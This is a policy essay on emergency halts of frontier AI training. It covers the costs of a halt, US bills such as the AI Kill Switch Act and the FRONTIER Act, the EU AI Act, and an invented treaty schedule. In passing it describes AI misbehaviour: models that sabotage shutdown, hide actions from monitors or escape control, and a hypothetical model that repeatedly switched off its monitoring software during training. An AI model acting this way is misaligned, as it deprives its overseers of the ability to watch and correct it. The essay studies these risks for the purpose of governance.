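In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on shared safety rules. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No laboratory adopted the pause, and calls for a slowdown have continued since (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

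The letter called for much more than any company did in 2026. Its six-month pause was almost twice as long as GPT-4's training and about four times the minimum length of Anthropic's delay. It called for all the main developers to stop together, in a way that outsiders could verify, so any one of them could wait for the rest to stop. It also responded to a general worry about where AI was heading, which six months of work could not settle. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly responded to faults in their own systems that they could find and repair alone.

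The companies' willingness to stop in 2026 therefore does not show that they would accept a pause like the one in the letter. Anthropic's chief executive announced the November delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants the industry to slow down, but in the same essay he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

### Review windows in US policy

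The US government has debated similar lengths of time, but for reviewing finished models. In May 2026 President Trump declined to sign a draft order that would have given the government up to 90 days of access to the most powerful models before their release. Technology companies had pressed for 14 days, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. The order he signed on 2 June gives the government 30 days, according to the Hungarian news site 444, which describes this access as compulsory. The May draft had ruled out any mandatory approval.

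A review window before release costs the company less than a halt of the same length, because the company can keep using its chips to train its next model and loses mainly sales. The window also gives the government less control, since the harms of summer 2026 came from models that the companies had not yet released. Thirty days would be enough for the kind of testing METR did on o3 and not much more. Fourteen days would be too short for it. Ninety days would give testers time to report a fault, wait for the repair and test again.

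Another kind of wait limits how soon a company may use a new model to build its successor. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little human involvement. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to investors' pressure for new models, but a company that waits alone also risks falling behind its rivals, whereas a general rule would make them wait too.

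In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. He supposes that AI might reach a dangerous level only six model generations after such self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would then postpone that outcome by 84 days, even if nobody else raced ahead.

### What each length costs

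A halt that covers one company lets its rivals move ahead. One way to estimate by how much is to use METR's measure of AI ability, the length of software task, in a skilled person's working time, that AI agents complete unaided half the time. In METR's data up to April 2026, which Globaia reproduces, that length doubled every 129 days. Rounded to four months, the growth over a halt of *t* months is

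2^(*t*/4)

so developers outside the halt gain a factor of about 1.08 in two weeks, 1.4 in 60 days and 2.8 in six months.

This is a rough guide. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, since in six months the task length would grow by a factor of 4 if it doubled every three months, but only by a factor of 2 if it doubled every six. The measure covers software tasks at a 50% success rate, and a model that can do tasks 1.4 times as long is not 1.4 times as useful or as dangerous. The trend also combines the best models of several companies, so the best rival may release nothing during a short halt.

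A halted company can still make progress, because its researchers can continue smaller experiments. If it improves at the same rate as its rivals after restarting, the halt sets it back only by the length of the halt. A company three months ahead of its rivals would still lead by six weeks after a six-week halt. The setback could grow if AI speeds up AI research, because a company with a better model would then also improve faster. METR reported in November that AI assistance had nearly doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, according to UNN. A halt that also stopped the company from using its newest model internally could therefore set it back further than the formula implies.

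The hardware cost of a halt is easier to estimate. According to Epoch AI's figures, training Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days, or 4.5 × 10¹⁹ a second. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, the run used about 110,000 chips. A halt that left 100,000 chips idle would cost $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, or $7.2 million at $3.

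Few of them would stand idle, however. During OpenAI's August pause, smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and a company can also use its chips to serve customers. The table assumes that this other work recovers three quarters of the hardware's value. It also shows how much value the saved training loses, based on Epoch AI's rates of progress. The last result it gives is the chance of danger above which the halt is worthwhile, based on the invented figures used earlier.

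| Length of halt | Growth in task length elsewhere | Cost if chips stand idle | Cost if other work recovers three quarters | Value lost by saved training | Chance of danger needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.08 times | $67 million | $17 million | 5% | 2% |
| 30 days | 1.2 times | $144 million | $36 million | 11% | 4% |
| 60 days | 1.4 times | $288 million | $72 million | 21% | 8% |
| 90 days | 1.7 times | $432 million | $108 million | 29% | 11% |
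| Six months | 2.8 times | $876 million | $219 million | 50% | 21% |

Even six months of idle chips would cost about 1% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised by selling shares to the public in November. Losing a lead could cost far more. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos from February to June. Anthropic has called its delays costly without estimating their cost. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning it announced the November delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not measure what investors thought the delay would cost.

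Safer training also remains an expense after a halt ends. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. A company that restarts under such conditions bears this expense for as long as the conditions last, whereas the cost of the halt itself stops growing when the halt ends.

### Choosing a period

A halt has to last long enough to finish an investigation. Two weeks is about enough to find and close a gap like the one OpenAI found in September, so it suits the first order. If the fault lies in how the model behaves, outside testers need at least three weeks and the company may need a month to repair the model's training. Testing the repaired version takes another week, which brings the total to about 60 days. Some of this work can overlap, but investigators also lose days waiting for access and documents.

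A halt should also be short enough that the company can bear the loss if the halt was a mistake. In sixty days, the company would lose a fifth of the value of its saved work, between $72 million and $288 million in hardware costs, and two months of its lead. A large developer would probably survive this serious loss. A small company with one model and little money could fail, so the agency might have to pay its costs sooner. After about six months, a run halted halfway may not be worth finishing, and a temporary halt would in effect have cancelled it.

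Finally, a halt that applies to one company has to end before the evidence for it is out of date. Test results stay true of a frozen checkpoint, but the case for freezing it weakens as other developers reach the same ability, because the harm can then come from their models. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks that leading models can do doubles in about four months. An agency relying on results older than that would be restricting one company for an ability that several others may have. The case for a halt that covered every developer would not weaken in this way.

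Test results go out of date much faster once training restarts. In just three days of RL, Mythos Preview learned the habits that Anthropic had to undo. The agency should therefore test the model again within days of the restart, rather than rely on the results that ended the halt.

These limits suggest a first order of 14 days, a confirmed halt of up to 60 days counted from the first order, and no more than two 30-day extensions, each based on new tests. The total would be 120 days, just under one doubling time. The 60-day limit has the weakest support because it depends on a few cases in which the companies investigated themselves and on a short test of a model from 2025. An agency that kept records of its investigations could set a better limit after two or three halts.

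The whole schedule assumes a fault that somebody can find and repair within weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, doubts that the most important danger can be fixed that quickly. He thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because he considers the American lead far too short to allow years of delay without an agreement.

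If Lifland is right, neither 60 nor 120 days of testing would settle the matter. At each renewal, reviewers would find the danger as large as before, as WHO's polio committee has for more than twelve years. States that accept his argument would need a lasting agreement, reached through ordinary procedures. An emergency halt could at most keep one dangerous run from finishing while they negotiated.

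## Emergency halts of AI: powers, bills and a worked order

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control law to make Anthropic take two finished models out of service. Members of Congress have since proposed powers designed for such orders. The table compares the export power with two House bills and the European Union's AI Act. All four let an official act against a model, but none requires a legislature or council to confirm the order.

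| Power | Trigger | Does it reach training? | When an order lapses | Who confirms it | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export law | A threat to national security, as the Commerce Department sees it | Only indirectly | No set date | Nobody | Mainly the department itself |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | An incident that has already happened | Probably not | No set date | Nobody | The same official, then an appeals court |
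| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, though perhaps not in a run's first weeks | After 45 days, then every 90 days unless renewed | The same official | A hearing officer, then a district court |
| EU AI Act | A breach of the rules or a systemic risk | No | No set date | Nobody | The EU's courts |

### The hold on Anthropic's models

The models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against them. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This probably explains why the directive singled out foreign nationals, although Anthropic's other users lost access too.

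Export law sets no expiry date for such a directive. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts the department's decisions from most of the judicial review that ordinarily applies to federal agencies. The models were back after 18 days, but no rule required the hold to end then.

The directive did not stop Anthropic from training new models. A broader one might have slowed that work too, because many AI researchers are foreign nationals and export rules apply to employees as well as customers.

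*Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), from the libertarian R Street Institute, quotes its fellow Adam Thierer, who objected that companies out of favour with the administration could end up withdrawing models "late on a Friday afternoon" to satisfy officials. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the administration had barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. This does not show that the June directive was a reprisal, but outsiders had little means of ruling that out because the department did not have to publish its evidence.

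### A switch for models already in use

On 23 July 2026, U.S. representatives introduced two bills that would create emergency powers over AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote the shorter one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown or a milder measure after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred.

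Covered incidents include a system's unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include some conduct that need not cause any damage, such as sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding actions from monitors, or pursuing a goal that nobody gave the system. Because the trigger requires misbehaviour, false alarms should be rare. However, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so an order cannot be based on test results alone.

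An order would have no end date. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Congress would receive a report but would not vote on the order.

The AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this excludes models still in training and models released this year, which had no revenue last year. The Secretary must update the definitions annually, so a later rule could cover some of these models.

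Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the June hold and the attack on Hugging Face, but it fits neither case well. In June the government had a report that users could get around a model's safeguards, which the bill does not list as an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The Secretary could reply that the breach was not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the model had left that environment, but the bill would still not cover an unreleased model.

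The bill was still in committee in late November. House Democrats have since elected Lieu to their leadership, and he wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January.

### The FRONTIER Act's two orders

The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its section 8 is much closer to a time-limited emergency restriction. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary cross-posted from the Canary Institute's blog, welcomes the mention of internal use because the most capable models at any moment are running inside the companies that made them.

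The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also come from one of a few causes, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after hearing the company, but without notice if the danger was too imminent to give it. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the government would have to show adequate evidence, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The order would lapse seven days after that decision or 45 days after it began, whichever came first. A company that requested a hearing on the first day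 could therefore limit the order to about 38 days.

To go further, the Secretary would need to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding on the current facts each time. Trade safeguards require a similar new finding, but they are capped at eight years, and the bill has no equivalent cap.

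Congress would receive each order within three days but would not vote on it. The same official would issue, confirm and renew the order, as the Director-General of the World Health Organization does with health emergencies. The Secretary would choose the hearing officer. Except on constitutional grounds, a court could review the provisional order only after a final order, so a company that lost 45 days to a mistake might never get its case before a judge. The government would not owe the company compensation.

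The bill does have a strong rule for ending orders. The Secretary must rescind an order once its stated criteria are met or the activity would no longer present the risk, and must answer a company's request to rescind within 14 days.

It is unclear whether the power covers the whole of a training run. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A run like Grok 3's, which used 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days, would pass that threshold after about 26 days, and a company might argue that there was no frontier model to suspend before then. A court could well reject this argument, because a company counts as a frontier developer from the moment it starts such a run. Adding a few words to the definition would remove the doubt.

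The commentary on the Canary Institute's blog raises a different worry, that the power might go unused. The Secretary would not have to act on a warning. Only licensed auditors would have a duty to refer a danger for an emergency order, and only about five companies would have to hire them. An official can refuse to use a power for bad reasons, and a confirmation vote cannot correct that because there is no order to vote on.

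### Other drafts and other governments

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend one. The danger would have to be near-term, on much the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, and arise from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Requiring a judge's approval before a halt protects the company better than a hearing weeks afterward. It adds little delay if a judge is available at once, as judges are for temporary restraining orders. The drawback is that a judge with no technical staff has to decide based on the department's early, limited evidence. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker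 than the FRONTIER Act.

Bullock was harsher after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 30 November setting out principles for legislation, including government authority to block models that fail independent safety tests. Bullock liked the essay but noted that the one federal bill Anthropic had promoted lacked most of what the essay recommended, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

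Several other proposals include emergency or blocking powers without settled time limits. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models, along with a legal duty of care for AI companies. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, with due process for the companies. The announcement doesn't specify how long an order would last or who would confirm it. Beyer said the sponsors were still taking advice on the text, so they could add both.

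The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest, permanently banning superintelligent AI and suspending the development of advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The suspension would end when that condition was met, not on a fixed date. The American suspension of risky virus research also depended on a condition, and it stayed in force when officials missed their deadline by 321 days.

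Only one of the American bills gives Congress anything like a confirmation vote, and that vote is on changing a definition. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. If Congress did nothing, the existing definition would remain, even if it were outdated.

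The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a company could go on training a successor after the Commission took a dangerous model off sale.

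Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under cyber-security regulation and let ministers give regulated companies directions on national security grounds. A power over data centres could in principle reach AI training that a power over products misses. It would also be easy to use too broadly, since the same data centre may serve banks and hospitals.

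California's main AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents but gives no official the power to stop a model. In 2024 the legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, including its training, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would displace SB 53, though Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan has since proposed to let states keep stricter rules.

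### Whether rising majorities suit AI

Ackerman's case for rising majorities assumes that the panic behind an emergency fades and that the harm done by emergency powers grows. But a flaw in how a company trains its models is as dangerous on day 200 as on day one unless somebody fixes it, and it may become more dangerous as the company adds computing power.

Much of Ackerman's reasoning still applies. The first evidence of a dangerous model is likely to be one alarming result that nobody has had time to repeat. A longer halt also does more harm, because the saved work loses value and the company falls behind. It leaves more room for abuse as well, since an official who controls a company's most valuable project can use that control to extract concessions on other matters, and the company will concede more as the halt goes on. Thierer's suspicion of the June hold, fair or not, would be much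 harder to dismiss after eight months than after 18 days.

Evidence can also weaken the case for a halt even when the flaw, if it exists, is permanent. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that each round of tests has an even chance of exposing a dangerous model and never condemns a safe one. After *n* clean rounds the chance of danger is

0.2 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.2 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.8)

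or about 11% after one round, 6% after two and 3% after three. With the invented figures used earlier, another 60 days of halt is worthwhile above about 8%. The council should therefore renew the halt after one clean round and end it after two. A rising majority roughly follows this decline.

It does so only if the tests are good. If each round had a 5% chance of exposing a dangerous model, three clean rounds would lower the estimated chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to about 18%. The halt would be almost as justified as before, yet the required majority would have risen after each round. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that tests are this weak. In the essay that Common Dreams describes, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so judging models case by case will give companies a stamp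 of approval while doing little for safety.

The direction of political bias may also differ, because the halted company's home state and its allies want the halt to end. If the bias is already against renewal, requiring a larger majority for each renewal strengthens it.

A council could tie the majority required to extend a halt to the evidence instead of the calendar. The requirement might stay at 60% as long as independent testers had reproduced the fault since the last vote, and rise only when they had not. A halt on a proven danger would then not lapse merely because the required majority had risen over time. However, the testers' report would become the main subject of dispute, and the rule would not help with a danger that no present test can show, which calls for an ordinary law.

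### One order, from day 0 to day 270

The following schedule for the invented council of 35 states is an illustration, not a recommendation. A simple majority of all members, 18 votes, must confirm the director's order by day 14, and the halt then lasts until day 60. The council can renew the halt three times, for 60 days each, with the votes of 60%, 70% and then 80% of all members. The schedule allows up to 240 days so that the example includes every threshold, although 120 days seemed enough for the repairable faults of 2026.

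On day 0 the director halts one company's reinforcement learning run after the model switched off its monitoring software nine times in 50 trials. The company replies that the test was badly designed. The order names the run and its saved copies, and forbids further training and any use of the model with tools. It allows the agency's tests and the company's repair work on an isolated network. It records that the danger arises during training, because the model misbehaved on the company's own computers, and lists the results that would end the halt early.

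| Day of vote | Effect if it passes | Yes votes needed | Yes | No | Abstaining or absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Halt confirmed to day 60 | 18 | 27 | 4 | 4 |
| 57 | Renewed to day 120 | 21 | 26 | 6 | 3 |
| 117 | Renewed to day 180 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 2 |
| 177 | Renewed to day 240 | 28 | 23 | 10 | 2 |

By day 12 the agency's testers have repeated the trials and seen the behaviour in 11 of 50. Only the company's home state and three allies vote no. By day 57 the company has found training tasks that rewarded the model for getting round restrictions, and it has restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Nobody outside the company has tested the result, so nearly all the supporters continue to support the halt.

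On day 117 the testers report that the repaired model switched off its monitor once in 50 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be as high as one in ten. The renewal gets exactly the 25 votes it needs. On day 177 the testers report 300 trials without a failure, which suggests a true rate below about 1%. Twenty-three states, nearly two thirds of the council, vote to renew, five short of the 28 now required.

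Here the vote matches the evidence, but the rule did not require it to. If the testers had seen five failures in 300 trials and the same 23 states had voted yes, the halt would still have ended on the same day.

The run does not simply restart on day 180. The invented treaty sets conditions that ease in fixed steps, because governments have met the duty to loosen trade safeguards with token cuts:

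| Days | What the company may do | What stays forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 180 to 210 | Train with a quarter of its former computing power, with inspectors present | Tools that reach the internet; any use of the model outside the run |
| 210 to 240 | Train at full power; use the model internally | Using it to build other models; release |
| 240 to 270 | Use the model for any internal work | Release, until a last round of tests |

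Each step takes effect without a vote. The director can stop a step only by issuing a new order based on new test results, and the council would again have to confirm that order within 14 days. From day 270 the ordinary rules apply.

After a halt this long, the company may prefer to abandon the training run and start another. The conditions should therefore also apply to any new model it builds from the old model's weights or outputs.

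The FRONTIER Act bill sets a much higher bar than the invented treaty for starting a halt, but a lower one for continuing it. To order the same halt, the Secretary would first have had to find that a model which disabled its monitor in a test threatened an imminent disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Nine trials in 50 are hardly enough to show that. The provisional order would have expired by day 45 and a final order by day 135, and the Secretary alone could then have renewed the final order to day 225. But the results on day 177 would probably have obliged the Secretary to lift it at once.

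### Ways around the order

A company could evade a halt by describing reinforcement learning as evaluation, product tuning or safety research, much as presidents have avoided a deadline by denying that there were "hostilities". The exemption for structured testing in the AI Kill Switch Act would encourage this. An order can guard against it by forbidding acts instead of purposes. Any computation that changes the model's weights would count as training, whatever the company called it, and only the experiments listed in the order would be exempt. Under a useful version of this rule in the FRONTIER Act, an order also covers models that a company makes by modifying the halted one, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the order provides otherwise.

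The company could split the run into smaller ones that each fall below the rules' threshold. If one run continues from another's checkpoint, the drafters can count their computation together, as the FRONTIER Act does for later fine-tuning of the same model. Independent small runs are harder to regulate, because better methods keep making the resulting models stronger. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI estimates, a company could match today's run of 10²⁶ operations with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. The bill lets officials raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The Canary Institute's commentary proposes reversing this, and a treaty for halts should at least allow the director to name a particular run below the threshold based on its test results.

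The work could move to another country. Section 8 would bind the company's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them in the forbidden work, so a foreign subsidiary could not lawfully take over the run. A treaty could also require every member to refuse to host the run, and require the company to leave the saved copies under seal where they were on day 0. These clauses would work only among members, so they would not reach engineers who resign and rebuild the model from memory in a country outside the treaty.

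Either side can benefit from changing the legal basis. After losing the vote on day 177, the director might reissue the halt as a security measure. The FRONTIER Act forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, and it allows federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8. But an official who cited foreign espionage instead could probably still use export law, as in June, so the time limit has to cover any measure with substantially the same effect, as with trade safeguards. The company might place the run under a defence contract. The bill excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and a government that wanted the model could argue that the exclusion covered the work. A treaty would therefore have to apply to military runs too.

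The home state could also gather a bloc of eight members, enough to defeat the last renewal even if none of them believes the model is safe. Excluding the home state from the vote would barely help, since its allies would still vote. The conditions from day 180 would work better, because the bloc would win only a slow restart under inspection.

None of these clauses solves the problem of a home state that refuses to make its company stop. Suppose that on day 15 it declares the training run vital to its defence and tells the engineers to carry on. The other members can withhold chips or access to their markets, but the states most likely to refuse are the United States and China, which could withstand that pressure longer than anyone else. If the treaty required a notice period for withdrawal longer than the longest halt, a state could not lawfully leave to escape an order already in force.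 The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea announced in January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day.
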